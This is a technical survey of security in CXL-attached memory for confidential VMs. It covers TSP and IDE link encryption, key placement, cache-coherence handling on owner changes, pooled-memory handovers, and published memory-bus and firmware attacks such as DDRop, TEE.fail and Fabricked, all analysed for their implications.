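Clearing a key erases all the memory that uses it. This works well when a VM shuts down, but not when a running VM returns a few pages to the hypervisor. Those pages still need overwriting, or access control that keeps the next user from reading the old data.

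The original test for range keys had an error that could have led to unsafe devices. After the host cleared the key, the test wrote a new pattern and required the device to return it. A device could hardly pass without storing the data unencrypted or under another key. In March 2025, the CXL Consortium reversed the requirement, so the data read back must now match neither the old pattern nor the new one. A range that has lost its key must stop working until it gets another.

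### Whether the link still needs encryption

With target-based encryption, data crosses the link unencrypted unless IDE is on. A system that encrypts its DRAM but not the link protects data if the memory modules are stolen, but an interposer on the link can still read all the data that crosses it.

The case for leaving IDE off depends on the processor encrypting the data. In a mailing-list thread about Linux's IDE patch, Alexey Kardashevskiy pointed out that some CXL devices also read and write the data they store. Such devices cannot rely on the processor's memory encryption, so IDE makes sense for them. The kernel developer's argument that IDE is optional when the processor encrypts was a reply to this point, and it relied on TSP dealing only with general memory expanders.

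The answer is fair for plain expanders but does not resolve Kardashevskiy's objection. The CXL Consortium's 2024 amendment added memory whose coherence the device tracks, for the stated purpose of "target side compute". TSP therefore now covers devices that process data, and these need plaintext, which has to cross the link.

Even for a plain expander, leaving IDE off allows replay as well as forged TEE marks. An interposer can record the encrypted line in one reply and insert it into a later reply for the same address. The line still decrypts correctly, so the VM receives an old value. IDE's counter would let the processor detect the replay. Operators worried about interposers therefore have reason to leave IDE on with either kind of encryption. Those worried only about stolen modules and eavesdropping can reasonably switch it off when the processor encrypts.

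Switches complicate the choice because they decrypt ordinary IDE traffic. The CXL Consortium noted in 2024 that memory on a switched fabric may require initiator-based encryption to keep switches out of the trusted computing base. The CXL Consortium's *Link IDE Switch Passthrough* (2026) instead has the switch forward IDE traffic without decrypting it, but only between one host and one CXL device.

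### Trust, keys and computing in the device

Warner compared encryption in the host with IDE plus encryption in the device. The table follows that comparison and adds the distinction between CKIDs and ranges. Its key counts come from Intel's documents.

| | Processor encrypts | Device encrypts, key by CKID | Device encrypts, key by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | Processor | Device, and the host if it supplied the key | Device, and the host if it supplied the key |
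| Plaintext in the device | No | Yes | Yes |
| What IDE adds on the cable | Integrity, freshness, hidden addresses | All of these, and secrecy of the data | All of these, and secrecy of the data |
| Number of keys | At most 32,767 on Intel processors | Set by the device; 2,048 in Intel's example | Set by the device |
| Separate key for each VM | Yes | Yes | Only if each VM has its own range |
| Compression or computing in the device | No | Yes | Yes |

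Intel's architecture allows at most 32,767 keys, but a given processor may support fewer, and the firmware divides them between ordinary and confidential VMs. A memory device would need to store two 32-byte keys per VM for AES-XTS with 256-bit strength, one for the data and one for the address-dependent part of the calculation. A table for 2,048 VMs would therefore take 128 KiB, which a controller chip could plausibly hold.

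Separate keys for each VM matter because the TE State does not separate confidential VMs from each other. If a processor fault let tenant A request tenant B's line, tenant A would get the data if they shared a key, but only noise if their keys were separate. Separate keys would not stop tenant A from overwriting the line.

The strongest practical argument for encrypting data in the device is that the device can then compress and process it. Compression relies on patterns, which good ciphertext lacks. A 512 GB expander could hold about 1 TB of data that compresses to half its size, but not if the processor encrypts the data first. Encrypting at the processor also prevents the device from searching, filtering or adding up values.

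Encrypting in the processor has a smaller advantage in latency. Warner puts decryption in the device at about 20 ns per read, or 7–9% of the total access times that Liu and colleagues measured for purpose-built expanders. Decryption in the processor also adds delay, so Intel offers a mode that bypasses encryption for ordinary memory. Processor encryption saves time mainly when IDE is left out, but leaving it out removes protection against interposers.

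An expander that only stores data has little use for plaintext, so encryption in the processor is the better choice. It prevents the device's firmware, its manufacturer and any switches from reading a tenant's data. Target-based encryption makes sense when the device compresses or processes data, and then IDE should be compulsory. An operator can also combine the two, as Warner mentions, but the second layer adds delay and does not restore the device's ability to compress.

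### Integrity, freshness and repeated ciphertext

Both options normally use AES-XTS, which conceals data but does not detect changes to it. Intel explains that the cipher treats a 64-byte cache line as four separate 16-byte blocks. If an attacker changes one bit of a stored block, the whole block decrypts to unpredictable data, and the hardware passes that data to the program. Unpredictable data may still help the attacker. For example, a one-byte field in which zero means "no access" would become nonzero 255 times out of 256.

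Because the four blocks in a line are independent, an attacker can also replay old data in one quarter of the line and leave the rest up to date.

Confidentiality is also limited, because the same plaintext written to the same address produces the same ciphertext. For example, a 16-byte block that contains only a flag for whether a customer's payment succeeded has two possible ciphertexts at a given address. An attacker who can match one of them to a known outcome can read every later result. Intel calls this a dictionary attack and rates its protection of confidentiality against physical attackers as only partial, because AES-XTS is sound only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once. Software can mix random data into sensitive blocks, but this data takes up space and must be replaced on each write.

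On a CXL device, the hypervisor might be able to carry out this attack without physical access to the hardware. If the processor encrypts the data and neither the processor nor the device checks reads, the hypervisor can repeatedly read a confidential VM's line and watch the ciphertext change. Intel's processors prevent this for local memory by returning a fixed pattern when ordinary software reads a confidential VM's line. Read access control in a CXL device also prevents it, so it is still useful when the processor encrypts.

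Intel offers two levels of integrity for local memory, which show what memory encryption can currently achieve:

| Protection | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, integrity and replay protection against software | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy against physical attack | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity against physical attack | No | Partial |
| Replay protection against physical attack | No | No |

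Logical integrity uses one ownership bit per cache line and works much like TSP's implicit state changes. Intel also handles the partial writes that TSP's compliance tests leave out. If a confidential VM changes 8 bytes of a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor zeroes the other 56 bytes and marks the line as corrupt, so the hypervisor's bytes cannot be treated as the VM's own.

Cryptographic integrity adds a 28- or 29-bit authentication code (MAC) to each line, calculated from the ciphertext, the address and the ownership bit. With a 28-bit code, an arbitrary change would go undetected about once in 268 million attempts. Intel stores the code in bits that memory normally uses for error correction, which saves bandwidth but makes the memory somewhat less reliable. The code does not detect replay, because an attacker who restores an old line can also restore its old code.

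This scheme would need changes to work on a CXL expander, because the device manages its own error correction and the processor cannot use those bits directly. The authentication code and the ownership bit would fit into the 32 metadata bits per line that CXL 3.1 allows, but TSP's minimum requirements for confidential computing do not include an authentication code.

A device that encrypts could also calculate and check the message authentication codes (MACs) itself. Intel's patent lists AES-GCM and a version of AES-XTS with a MAC as alternatives to plain AES-XTS. Both alternatives would detect changes to data in the DRAM chips, but not tampering by the controller that checks the MACs. For memory integrity, the patent proposes either MACs or ownership tracking. Neither protects against an attacker with access to the DRAM who restores an old line together with its MAC and ownership mark.

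To detect that, the device would need version numbers protected from rollback, for example by the hash tree that Dong and colleagues describe. The device's controller could reasonably maintain the tree. The additional reads would then use the device's own memory bus rather than the CXL link, although each access could still take longer. The tenant would depend on the controller for freshness, even if the processor did all the encryption.

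## 2024–2025: accelerators, pooled memory and the cases left out

TSP began with the simplest arrangement, in which a host processor tracks the cached copies of the memory it uses (HDM-H). In 2024 the CXL Consortium drafted a change notice extending TSP to memory that tracks its own cached copies (HDM-DB) and allowing accelerators to send requests too. The notice amended CXL 3.1 and became part of CXL 3.2.

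### Accelerators as initiators

In CXL 3.1, only hosts could be TSP initiators. The notice adds "peer devices", which are initiators, such as accelerators, that have no CXL root ports. Like a host, a peer device must connect directly to the memory device.

This adds another chip to the TCB, because the memory device relies on the initiator to mark requests correctly. An accelerator with a firmware bug that marked all its requests as TEE could read or overwrite any TEE memory within its reach, whichever VM owned it. Separate keys for each VM would prevent only the reading. The notice's threat model excludes this case by defining the participants as initiators and targets with a "correct and error free implementation of the protocol".

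### A stale copy after a change of owner

When a line of HDM-DB memory changes owner, the TE State, the device's directory of cached copies and the caches must all be consistent, or an outdated value may be read or written.

For example, a confidential VM changes an account balance in line X from 100 to 500. The new value is in the processor's cache, the device's DRAM still contains 100, and the directory lists the host as the owner of X. The VM then returns the page to the hypervisor, and the host tells the device to turn X into ordinary memory.

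If the device changed only the TE State, the 500 would stay in the cache, which might evict it much later as a write with a TEE mark. A device with write access control would drop that write, but one with implicit state changes would accept it, overwrite whatever the new owner had stored in X, and turn X back into TEE memory.

The notice prevents this by making the device call back cached copies before it changes anything. It does so with snoops, which the CXL Consortium's *CXL Tutorial* (2022) defines as messages that check a cache's copy of a line and can change its status. For line X, the sequence is:

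1. The host sends a TEUpdate message to clear the TE State.
2. The device sends BISnpInvTEE, a back-invalidate snoop. The last three letters tell the processor that X is still TEE memory.
3. The processor finds its copy, writes 500 back with a TEE mark, and drops the copy.
4. The device stores 500, because the mark on the write matches the TE State.
5. The device overwrites X with zeros, if it has that feature, and then clears the TE State.
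6. The hypervisor reads X. The request misses the cache and goes to the device, which returns zeros.

The order matters because if the device wrote the zeros before the snoop, step 3 would put the secret back into memory. If the device cleared the TE State first, the processor's write would arrive with the wrong mark.

Other requests for X may arrive while the device waits for the processor's answer. The device can block them or treat them as mismatches. It may briefly block the read channel, but blocking the write channel risks a deadlock, presumably because the write in step 3 has to use that channel.

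Snoops carry the TE State because processors organise their caches differently. Some processors ignore the TE State and drop every copy of the line, while others track cached lines by TE State and need it to find the right copy. The latter may keep a copy whose TE State does not match the snoop's, but only if they can guarantee that nothing will observe stale data, and they must use explicit state changes.

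The notice requires the device to snoop every affected address. One snoop covers at most four adjacent lines, so converting a 4 KiB page takes at least 16 snoops and converting 1 GiB takes about 4.2 million. Operators therefore have a reason to convert large regions rarely.

### Refused requests can damage the directory

A request that fails the access check can also lead to a stale read. Suppose a confidential VM's core holds line X exclusively and has changed it. The hypervisor then reads X without a TEE mark and gets all ones. The notice forbids the device from downgrading its directory entry from "exclusive" to "shared", as it might after a normal read, because its own processing unit could then take the old value from DRAM without asking the host for the newer one.

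Some existing devices cannot keep their directory correct after a mismatch, and the notice gives their designers two options. The device can snoop the line after the refused request and hold all new requests for it, including its own, until the snoop completes. Alternatively, it can set the "Initiator Actions Required Following TE State Mismatch" flag, and the host then has to flush the affected lines or keep them out of its caches.

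The flag is convenient for device makers but riskier for tenants, because the notice makes software responsible for the flushing. That software has to be inside the TCB, since a hypervisor that caused the mismatch on purpose has no reason to flush. A TEE Security Manager (TSM) that cannot ensure the flush should reject a device that sets the flag.

Unlike most TSP features, the new messages are compulsory. Any device that offers both TSP and HDM-DB must support all of them.

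### What TSP covers

The table follows the notice's scope list.

| Arrangement | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Memory device connected directly to the initiator | Yes |
| Multi-headed device with a direct link to each host | Yes |
| Dynamic capacity, which adds and removes memory while a host runs | Yes |
| Pooling, in which hosts use the same physical memory at different times | Yes |
| HDM-H and HDM-DB memory | Yes |
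| Sharing, in which hosts use the same memory at once | No |
| CXL switches and the devices behind them | No |
| Direct access between devices over CXL.mem or unordered I/O | No |
| 68-byte flits | No |

The public copy of the notice has lost its strike-through marks, so its list of exclusions still names HDM-DB and the flit format for port-based routing (PBR), a way of steering traffic through large fabrics. Both are deleted entries, since the notice adds them to the list of inclusions. Support for PBR flits does not extend to the switches that route them.

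Another entry excludes accelerators' access to Type 3 memory. It is probably a leftover too, because it conflicts with the notice's statement that directly attached accelerators can be initiators. The entries on switches and direct access between devices are genuine, because the CXL Consortium repeated them in a 2026 notice.

Because TSP excludes switches, it rules out large fabrics and also devices that divide their memory into logical devices for several hosts. Such a device has only one physical link, so it always needs a switch to sort the traffic, according to the CXL Consortium's *“Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification” Webinar Q&A Recap*. Under TSP, a pool therefore has to use a multi-headed device, whose number of ports limits the number of hosts.

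TSP's exclusion of direct access between devices affects GPUs. Speakers at a 2025 SNIA webinar did not expect GPUs to support CXL and use its memory directly in the usual way. They suggested that a GPU that needs more memory could access a Type 3 device through unordered I/O, a form of CXL.io traffic. TSP does not protect that path, and it does not cover pools in which several servers read the same KV cache.

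### Why a switch breaks the trust argument

TSP's checks depend on a trusted initiator at the other end of the memory device's link. An ordinary switch decrypts and rebuilds every flit, so a compromised one could mark an ordinary read as a TEE read, change the address or the key identifier, or send the reply to a different host. IDE would not detect any of this, and the memory device would be checking a mark that the switch had written.

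A hostile fabric manager would not even have to break into the switch. It could redirect a host's requests by changing the memory assignments.

The 2024 notice states that the consortium had not evaluated memory behind switches. It leaves the matter to a future version of TSP, which may require the processor to encrypt the data. According to the 2026 notice, TSP excludes switches from the TCB because many confidential computing architectures also exclude them.

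Even if the processor encrypted the data, the switch could still destroy lines with forged TEE writes and replay old ciphertext. To keep switches out of the TCB, a future version would also need to authenticate each message and its TEE mark over the whole path, with a counter to detect replays.

### CXL 3.2, CXL 4.0 and switches that cannot decrypt

CXL 3.2 came out on 3 December 2024. The CXL Consortium (2024) lists four security changes: TSP support for HDM-DB, wider IDE protection, storage for extra metadata bits in HDM-H memory, and more compliance tests.

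Error records in CXL 3.2 can now identify the head or logical device where an error occurred, which Natu expects to limit the damage to fewer hosts. The version also adds features for activating new firmware on a running device. Unless the TSP lock blocks the activation or the host measures the firmware again, the host would be relying on a measurement of code that the device no longer runs.

CXL 4.0 was released on 18 November 2025. The CXL Consortium (2025) highlighted double the link speed, bundled ports and better memory maintenance, but no security feature. Benavides and Wagh's article about the release has "Security" in its title but describes no security changes. The faster link shortens the time during which IDE's skid mode can release unchecked data. If the epoch lengths have stayed the same, 32 large flits now take 32 ns instead of 64 ns.

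Bundled ports let an accelerator combine several links to one host into a faster connection. The CXL Consortium's *Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification* (2025) explains that a single port controls TSP and IDE for the whole bundle. This should make it harder for a host to lock one link and leave another unlocked by mistake. The consortium has no current plans to extend bundling to multi-headed devices, so bundling does not help memory pools.

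Link IDE Switch Passthrough, an optional addition to CXL 4.0, is the change that does alter TSP's scope. An Nvidia engineer sponsored it, and the CXL Consortium last updated it in March 2026. It lets a switch forward encrypted CXL.cachemem flits without decrypting them. The host installs IDE keys only in its own root port and in the device, as if the two were directly connected.

A switch that cannot decrypt a flit cannot use the address inside it to choose a destination. Host software therefore pairs two of the switch's ports, and each port sends every CXL.cachemem flit it receives to the other. The switch replaces only the flit header and error-correction fields, which IDE does not protect.

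Setting up this path takes an extra reset. A CXL port normally agrees with its immediate neighbour on how much data each can buffer, but here the host and device must agree with each other. Software therefore brings up the links as usual, switches on the bypass, pauses the exchange of buffer limits and resets the links. It then lets the host and device negotiate through the switch. The longer path adds latency, and the notice suggests larger buffers at both ends to keep the link busy.

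The fixed pairing is also the main limitation. Each host's hierarchy can contain only one CXL device, although ordinary PCIe devices can share its switch. The notice also excludes 68-byte flits, port-based routing and devices divided into logical devices. It helps a server with one CXL accelerator and several PCIe cards, but not a switched memory pool.

The switch can still delay or drop traffic and observe its timing. It also processes CXL.io messages as normal, so the device's settings depend on TSP's lock and the encrypted SPDM session. According to the notice, CXL still has no end-to-end encryption, and developing it "may take significant time and effort".

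### Moving a block from one host to another

The operator of a multi-headed device that serves hosts A and B might want to reassign a 1 GiB block from a confidential VM on host A to one on host B. SNIA slides show the usual components that manage such a pool: an orchestrator, an agent on each host and a fabric manager. All of them normally belong to the operator, so none should be able to expose the data.

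The sequence below combines TSP's rules with the way dynamic capacity works:

1. The VM on host A returns the pages to its hypervisor, or shuts down.
2. Host A's TSM removes the VM's access and flushes the block from the processor's caches. With HDM-DB memory, the device's snoops call back the cached lines.
3. The TSM erases the data. It can have the device write zeros during an explicit state change, overwrite the block itself, or clear the device's encryption key if no other memory still in use depends on that key.
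4. The TSM sets the block's TE State to 0. If the device supports zeroing, one explicit state change can do this and the erasure together.
5. The agent on host A releases the block. The fabric manager then has the device withdraw it from A and offer it to B.
6. Host B's hypervisor assigns the block to the new VM.
7. Host B's TSM selects a key for the VM, either in the processor or in the device, and sets the TE State to 1.
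8. The new VM initialises the memory before it reads anything from it.

Host A has to erase the data to protect the old tenant, and Host B has to initialise the block to protect the new tenant from any data an attacker might have prepared in it.

Host B does not have to authenticate the device again if it did so at boot and the device has since stayed locked with the same firmware. The IDE keys can also stay the same. Neither tenant receives any evidence about the handover.

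The consortium describes dynamic capacity as "almost instantaneous", but a safe handover also has to wait for the memory to be erased. If the host overwrites the 1 GiB block over a 64 GB/s link, this takes about 17 ms.

The greatest danger arises if host A crashes before step 3, because its TSM can no longer erase anything and the fabric manager may reassign the block anyway. The block could then reach host B with the old data and a TE State of 1. A read by B's confidential VM would pass the access check. If the device encrypts the whole address range with a single key, it would decrypt the old tenant's data for the new one.

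Encryption in host A's processor would keep the old data unreadable even after a crash, a strong reason to prefer it for pooled memory. A buyer who needs encryption in the device should ask whether the device erases or re-keys a block by itself before offering it to another host.

A hostile fabric manager could also withdraw a block that a VM is still using, which would probably crash the VM. Or it could assign the same block to both hosts at once. That would turn pooling into sharing, and requests from confidential VMs on both hosts would carry matching marks. The device has to refuse the double assignment because neither host can see the other's assignments.

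These risks were still mostly in the future at the end of 2025, when the CXL Consortium described memory pooling as having promising proofs of concept and memory sharing as a work in progress.

### Space-Control: a proposal for shared memory

Sharing is harder to secure than pooling because there is no handover at which to erase data or change keys, and the TE State cannot show which host's VM may use a line. *Space-Control* (Goswami, Peisert and colleagues, 2026) proposes new hardware for part of this problem. It gives permission to individual processes, whereas CXL's own rules let every process on an authorised host use the shared memory. It also treats the host's operating system as untrusted.

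The design works as follows:

1. A process asks for a range of shared memory. A new engine in the processor gives the process a hardware number.
2. The fabric manager approves the request, adds it to a permission table in the shared memory, and issues an authentication code for the process.
3. Each time a core switches to the process, the engine checks its identity, which consists of the hardware number and the location of its page table.
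4. The processor attaches the number to the upper bits of every address that the process uses.
5. A checker between the last cache and the CXL port looks up each request in the table. It holds back stores until it has found a permission. It sends loads immediately but withholds the returned data until the lookup is complete.

Each table entry takes 64 bytes and covers at least 4 KiB, so the table needs at most 1.56% of the shared memory. A simple table with two permission bits for each of 128 processes on each of 256 hosts would need 8 KiB for every 4 KiB page, twice the memory it protects.

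Space-Control seems to save space by recording permissions less precisely. An exact list of 255 hosts with 127 processes each would need about 4 KB per entry, so Space-Control stores one set of hosts and one set of process numbers. If process 5 on host 1 and process 9 on host 2 may use a range, process 9 on host 1 would apparently pass the check too, provided the engine had authenticated it for some other range. The fabric manager would have to choose process numbers that avoid such combinations.

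The description of the identity check is also incomplete. The engine compares the fabric manager's code with one it calculates itself, but the published formulas for the two codes use different keys and inputs. The codes would not match, so a working design needs another step to link them.

Goswami and colleagues tested the design in a simulator with up to eight hosts, 16 GiB of remote memory and a set of graph-processing programs. The table compares the design's speed with that of CXL sharing that has no such checks.

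| Permission table | Cache for permissions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One entry for all the memory, one host | None | 7.3% on average |
| One entry for all the memory, eight hosts | None | 12.1% on average |
| One entry per 4 KiB page | None | From 5.7% to 3.8 times the unprotected cost per instruction |
| One entry per 4 KiB page | 16 KiB | 3.3% |

The 3.3% figure therefore depends on the cache, and programs with scattered memory accesses slowed most without one. Requiring a cache is reasonable, because even a 2 KiB one had a 99.9% hit rate. The simulation also assumes that encrypting a line of local memory takes at most one clock cycle, or 0.25 ns at the simulated 4 GHz. That is far below Warner's estimate for decryption in a memory device, so a real system may be slower.

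The main obstacle to using Space-Control for confidential VMs is its trust in the fabric manager, which holds the master key and approves every permission. In a cloud, the operator runs the fabric manager and could grant itself access. A confidential version would have to move the master key and permission approval into attested hardware or firmware.

The design also assumes that users run their programs directly on the host, and leaves virtual machines and enclaves to future work. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels. Because the processor performs the checks, every host on the pool needs the new hardware. A host without it would be restricted only by CXL's ordinary permissions.

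Revoking a permission also takes time. The fabric manager changes the table, and back-invalidate snoops remove the old entry from each host's cache. Accesses in progress can still succeed during a window of up to two snoops. This delay may be acceptable when a trusted program finishes its work, but less so when an operator is trying to cut off a compromised one.

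## 2024–2026: attacks on memory hardware and what they mean for CXL

The protocols described so far assume that a physical address refers to one memory cell and that a write to that address reaches it. Between 2024 and November 2026, researchers showed that neither assumption is safe on ordinary servers. They attacked DIMMs, the plug-in modules that hold a server's local memory, and the routing of memory traffic inside AMD processors. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Lübeck, Boje tried a similar attack on CXL with a purpose-built memory device.

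### Two addresses for one cell

Each DIMM carries a small configuration chip that reports the module's size. In BadRAM (2024), as Boje summarises it, false data in this chip makes the module look larger than it is, so the memory controller maps two address ranges to the same cells, an overlap called aliasing. A table like SEV-SNP's records an owner for each address, so it protects the address that a confidential VM uses but not the duplicate. BadRAM used such duplicates to leak and change the encrypted memory of confidential VMs.

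BadRAM required a tampered module, but Download More RAM (August 2026) creates aliases with software alone, because several manufacturers left the configuration chip writable. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that the exposed product lines make up more than half of the high-performance consumer memory market. The attack defeated isolation features in Windows 11, not confidential VMs. It requires privileged access, which a hostile hypervisor has, so server modules need the write protection that these consumer modules lack.

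A processor can test for aliases when it starts, and Boje notes that Intel TDX does. Battering RAM (2025) showed the limits of testing only at startup. Its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses "with just a flip of a switch" (the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. The attack broke the integrity of SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 but does not work on DDR5, which uses a different command format.

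### Listening and dropping writes on DDR5

TEE.fail (October 2025) works on DDR5, but it can only read memory traffic, not alter it. According to The Hacker News (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing under $1,000 to record all memory traffic in a DDR5 server. They extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding enabled. That feature stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext through the processor, but a probe attached to the memory bus can still read it.

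TEE.fail exploits the repeated ciphertext that AES-XTS produces. The attack broke confidentiality. It also broke attestation, because some of the stolen keys sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could also use such keys against confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs.

The DDRop attack (September 2026) uses an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor, so the old value stays in place and decrypts normally. According to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), the parts cost $159 and installation takes minutes. Once the interposer is installed, the attack runs entirely in software. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

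On Intel TDX, trusted firmware writes empty entries into every new page table. By dropping those writes, De Meulemeester and colleagues kept entries of their own in the table, which let a VM they controlled map any physical address. What they could do next depended on the integrity mode:

- In logical integrity mode, the default, they could corrupt the memory of other confidential VMs. Overwriting a victim's encrypted settings produces noise, but here noise was enough, because each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on the victim's debug flag. The hypervisor could then copy the VM's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings, leaving no trace in the victim's attestation.
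- Cryptographic integrity mode blocks tampering with memory that uses another VM's key. It does not stop attackers from rewriting the launch measurement of their own VM, so a VM with a backdoor can still pass attestation as a trusted one.

Intel had already acknowledged in its documents that neither mode protects against physical replay. DDRop showed that an attacker needs little equipment and can also undermine attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited and that a simple software patch is not feasible. Intel and AMD both place the attack outside their threat models. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD took the same position on TEE.fail and plans no mitigation.

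An attack on local memory could also expose data on a CXL device. Suppose a confidential VM keeps data on a TSP device that encrypts a whole address range with one key. An attacker who used DDRop to control a page table in local DRAM could map that range into another confidential VM. The processor would presumably mark the requests as TEE requests, and the device would accept them and return plaintext. If each VM had its own key, the attacker would get unreadable data. Nobody has demonstrated this attack, but it is another reason not to use one key for a whole range.

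### Misrouted memory inside AMD processors

Fabricked (April 2026) requires no physical access. Inside an AMD processor, a network called the Data Fabric carries requests between the cores, the memory controllers and PCIe devices. The right routes depend on the motherboard, so its boot firmware sets some of them, although SEV-SNP treats that firmware as untrusted.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that AMD's Infinity Fabric applies its routing rules for devices before its rules for DRAM, even to requests from AMD's Secure Processor. They used modified firmware to divert the Secure Processor's writes as it set up the page-ownership table. SEV-SNP then reported a successful start without its main protection in place, and the hypervisor could read and write confidential VMs' memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass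 hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 server processors, and AMD also listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

A month later, *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) described an attack in which the hypervisor moves the addresses of devices inside the processor. This redirects the Secure Processor's own memory accesses, causing it to write values that the attacker chose. AMD accepted this attack as within its threat model, unlike attacks that use interposers.

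Mior, which became public in November 2026, is the closest of these attacks to CXL. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes malicious routing that sends the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device instead of DRAM. The researchers used a graphics card, which could return the values the Secure Processor had written, so the start-up checks passed while part of the real ownership table stayed uninitialised.

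The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 processor succeeded. AMD lists a fix in its SEV firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December.

None of the three attacks used a CXL device, so their relevance to CXL is an inference. A processor could block any graphics card from standing in for DRAM, but it cannot apply the same rule to CXL memory devices, because their purpose is to answer memory requests. It would instead have to track which addresses belong to which admitted device and keep its own security tables in memory it has verified. TSP locks the decoders in the device but leaves the processor's internal routing to its manufacturer.

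Under TSP, software that runs before the operating system decides whether to admit a CXL device. In the Fabricked experiments, Schlüter and colleagues replaced a module in the boot firmware, and SEV-SNP still activated. If ordinary boot firmware admits the CXL memory on such a machine, a trusted component has to repeat its checks.

### A CXL device with two names for every cell

Starting from Intel's example design, Boje built a Type 3 device on an FPGA with two 8 GB DDR4 modules. Linux on an Intel Xeon server listed it as 16 GiB of additional memory. Inside the device, a bridge turns the address in each CXL request into a DRAM address. Boje changed the bridge to set the top address bit to zero on every read and write. Only that bit distinguishes the upper 8 GiB from the lower, so addresses in both halves now mapped to the same cells.

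In ordinary RAM mode, in which Linux gives the memory to any program that needs it, the server froze whenever use passed about 8 GiB. Linux assumes that every page exists only once, so when the duplicates were in use, normal memory operations corrupted the kernel's lists of free pages and its usage counters. Boje could prevent Linux from using the duplicates by leaving the upper four of the eight 2 GiB blocks offline.

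For the measurements, Boje switched to Device DAX, a mode in which a test program accesses the device's memory directly and Linux does not allocate it. The program wrote a pattern to one half of the memory and checked whether the same pattern appeared in the other half. Each error listed in the table is a location where the two halves did not match.

| Test | Write lower half, read upper | Write upper half, read lower |
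|---|---|---|
| Early run, before the aliasing worked properly | 67,108,864 errors | 67,108,864 errors |
| 8 bytes written per cache line, no flushing | 14,027 errors | 16,524 errors |
| Whole cache lines written, caches flushed | 0 errors | 0 errors |

Each half contains about 134 million cache lines, and the aliasing showed up in 99.99% of them even without flushing. Boje attributes the remaining errors to old copies in the processor's caches. This explanation is consistent with the total size of the mismatched lines, about 1 MB, which fits easily in a server processor's cache. Caches would also hinder a real attacker, because data written under one address becomes visible under the other only after it has left the cache, and only if the cache no longer holds an old copy of the second address.

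Neither Linux nor the CXL hardware reported the aliasing, and Boje concludes that the host has no mechanism to detect a faulty decoder. That is true of existing hardware and software, but Boje's own test would detect a fixed alias if the host ran it at start-up. The test would not detect an alias that the device switched on later, as Battering RAM does. Boje did not build such a device but describes one, which could also target a single VM and would work with any generation of DRAM.

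The experiment did not attack a confidential VM. The attacker controlled both the host's operating system and the device, the alias was fixed in the design, and the device had no integrity checks. Boje notes that TDX did not yet support CXL memory and that confidential VMs keep their core security structures in local DRAM. The thesis is good evidence that a host accepts a device with a false address map, but it does not show how much an attacker would gain from such a device.

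The hypervisor gains less if the processor encrypts the data, because an alias then exposes only ciphertext, though the hypervisor could still save that ciphertext and restore it later. The device's TE State checks would not prevent this, because the untrustworthy device itself performs them.

In a pool, an alias could make two hosts' shares of the memory overlap. Neither host could see this in its own settings, and testing one host alone would not reveal it.

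### Whether attestation can catch a dishonest device

Attestation would detect some versions of Boje's device. A home-built copy would have no certificate from a recognised manufacturer. A commercial FPGA product could measure the file that configures its circuits, and the altered bridge would change that measurement. The host could then reject the device if it knew the correct value and the attacker could not alter the part that takes the measurement.

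Attestation would still miss a fault built into a fixed chip or into firmware that the manufacturer had signed. Boje warns that CXL devices combine components from many suppliers, any of which could contain a hidden alias. A host could periodically re-measure the device, but this would help only if activating the alias changed something the device measures.

TSP gives a tenant no evidence from the memory device itself, so the tenant relies on the processor's attestation report, which attacks on processors can undermine. TEE.fail stole keys that sign such reports, while DDRop, Fabricked and Mior produced genuine signatures on false reports. AMD has issued fixes for Fabricked and Mior, but TEE.fail and DDRop exploit the design of the memory encryption and still work for anyone who can install an interposer.

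Attestation helps exclude counterfeit devices and firmware with known flaws. To detect a genuine device that misbehaves, the processor has to check the data the device returns.

### Six threats and three set-ups

The table compares what link encryption and memory encryption achieve separately and together. It assumes that the processor is trustworthy and that stored data is encrypted with AES-XTS. Entries marked "inferred" follow from the protocols' design rather than from a published test or vendor statement.

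| Threat | IDE alone | IDE and target-based encryption | Initiator-based encryption, no IDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening on the link | Data and addresses hidden | Data and addresses hidden | Data hidden; addresses and repeated ciphertext visible (inferred) |
| Tampering on the link | Detected | Detected | Not reliably detected (inferred) |
| Probing the device's DRAM | Data readable | Data hidden; repeated ciphertext visible | Data hidden; repeated ciphertext visible |
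| Dishonest device | Can read and change data | Can read and change data | Can corrupt or replay data but not read it (inferred) |
| Replay of old data | Stopped on the link, not in the device | Stopped on the link, not in the device (inferred) | Not stopped (inferred) |
| Observing access patterns | Addresses hidden on the link, visible at the DRAM | Addresses hidden on the link, visible at the DRAM (inferred) | Addresses visible in both places (inferred) |

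The entries for the two set-ups with IDE reflect that IDE protects data and addresses on the cable but not inside the device. Even on the cable, skid mode lets the receiver release data before checking it. Target-based encryption hides stored data from a probe, but not from a malicious device, which controls the encryption engine and the keys.

Without IDE, addresses must stay readable on the cable for the device to use them, and someone with a probe could look for repeated ciphertext there, as TEE.fail does on a DIMM. Tampering with a block makes it decrypt to random data, which can be enough for an attacker, as the debug flag in the DDRop attack shows. The device never receives plaintext in this set-up, but it can still corrupt a line, return an old version of it or map two addresses to one cell.

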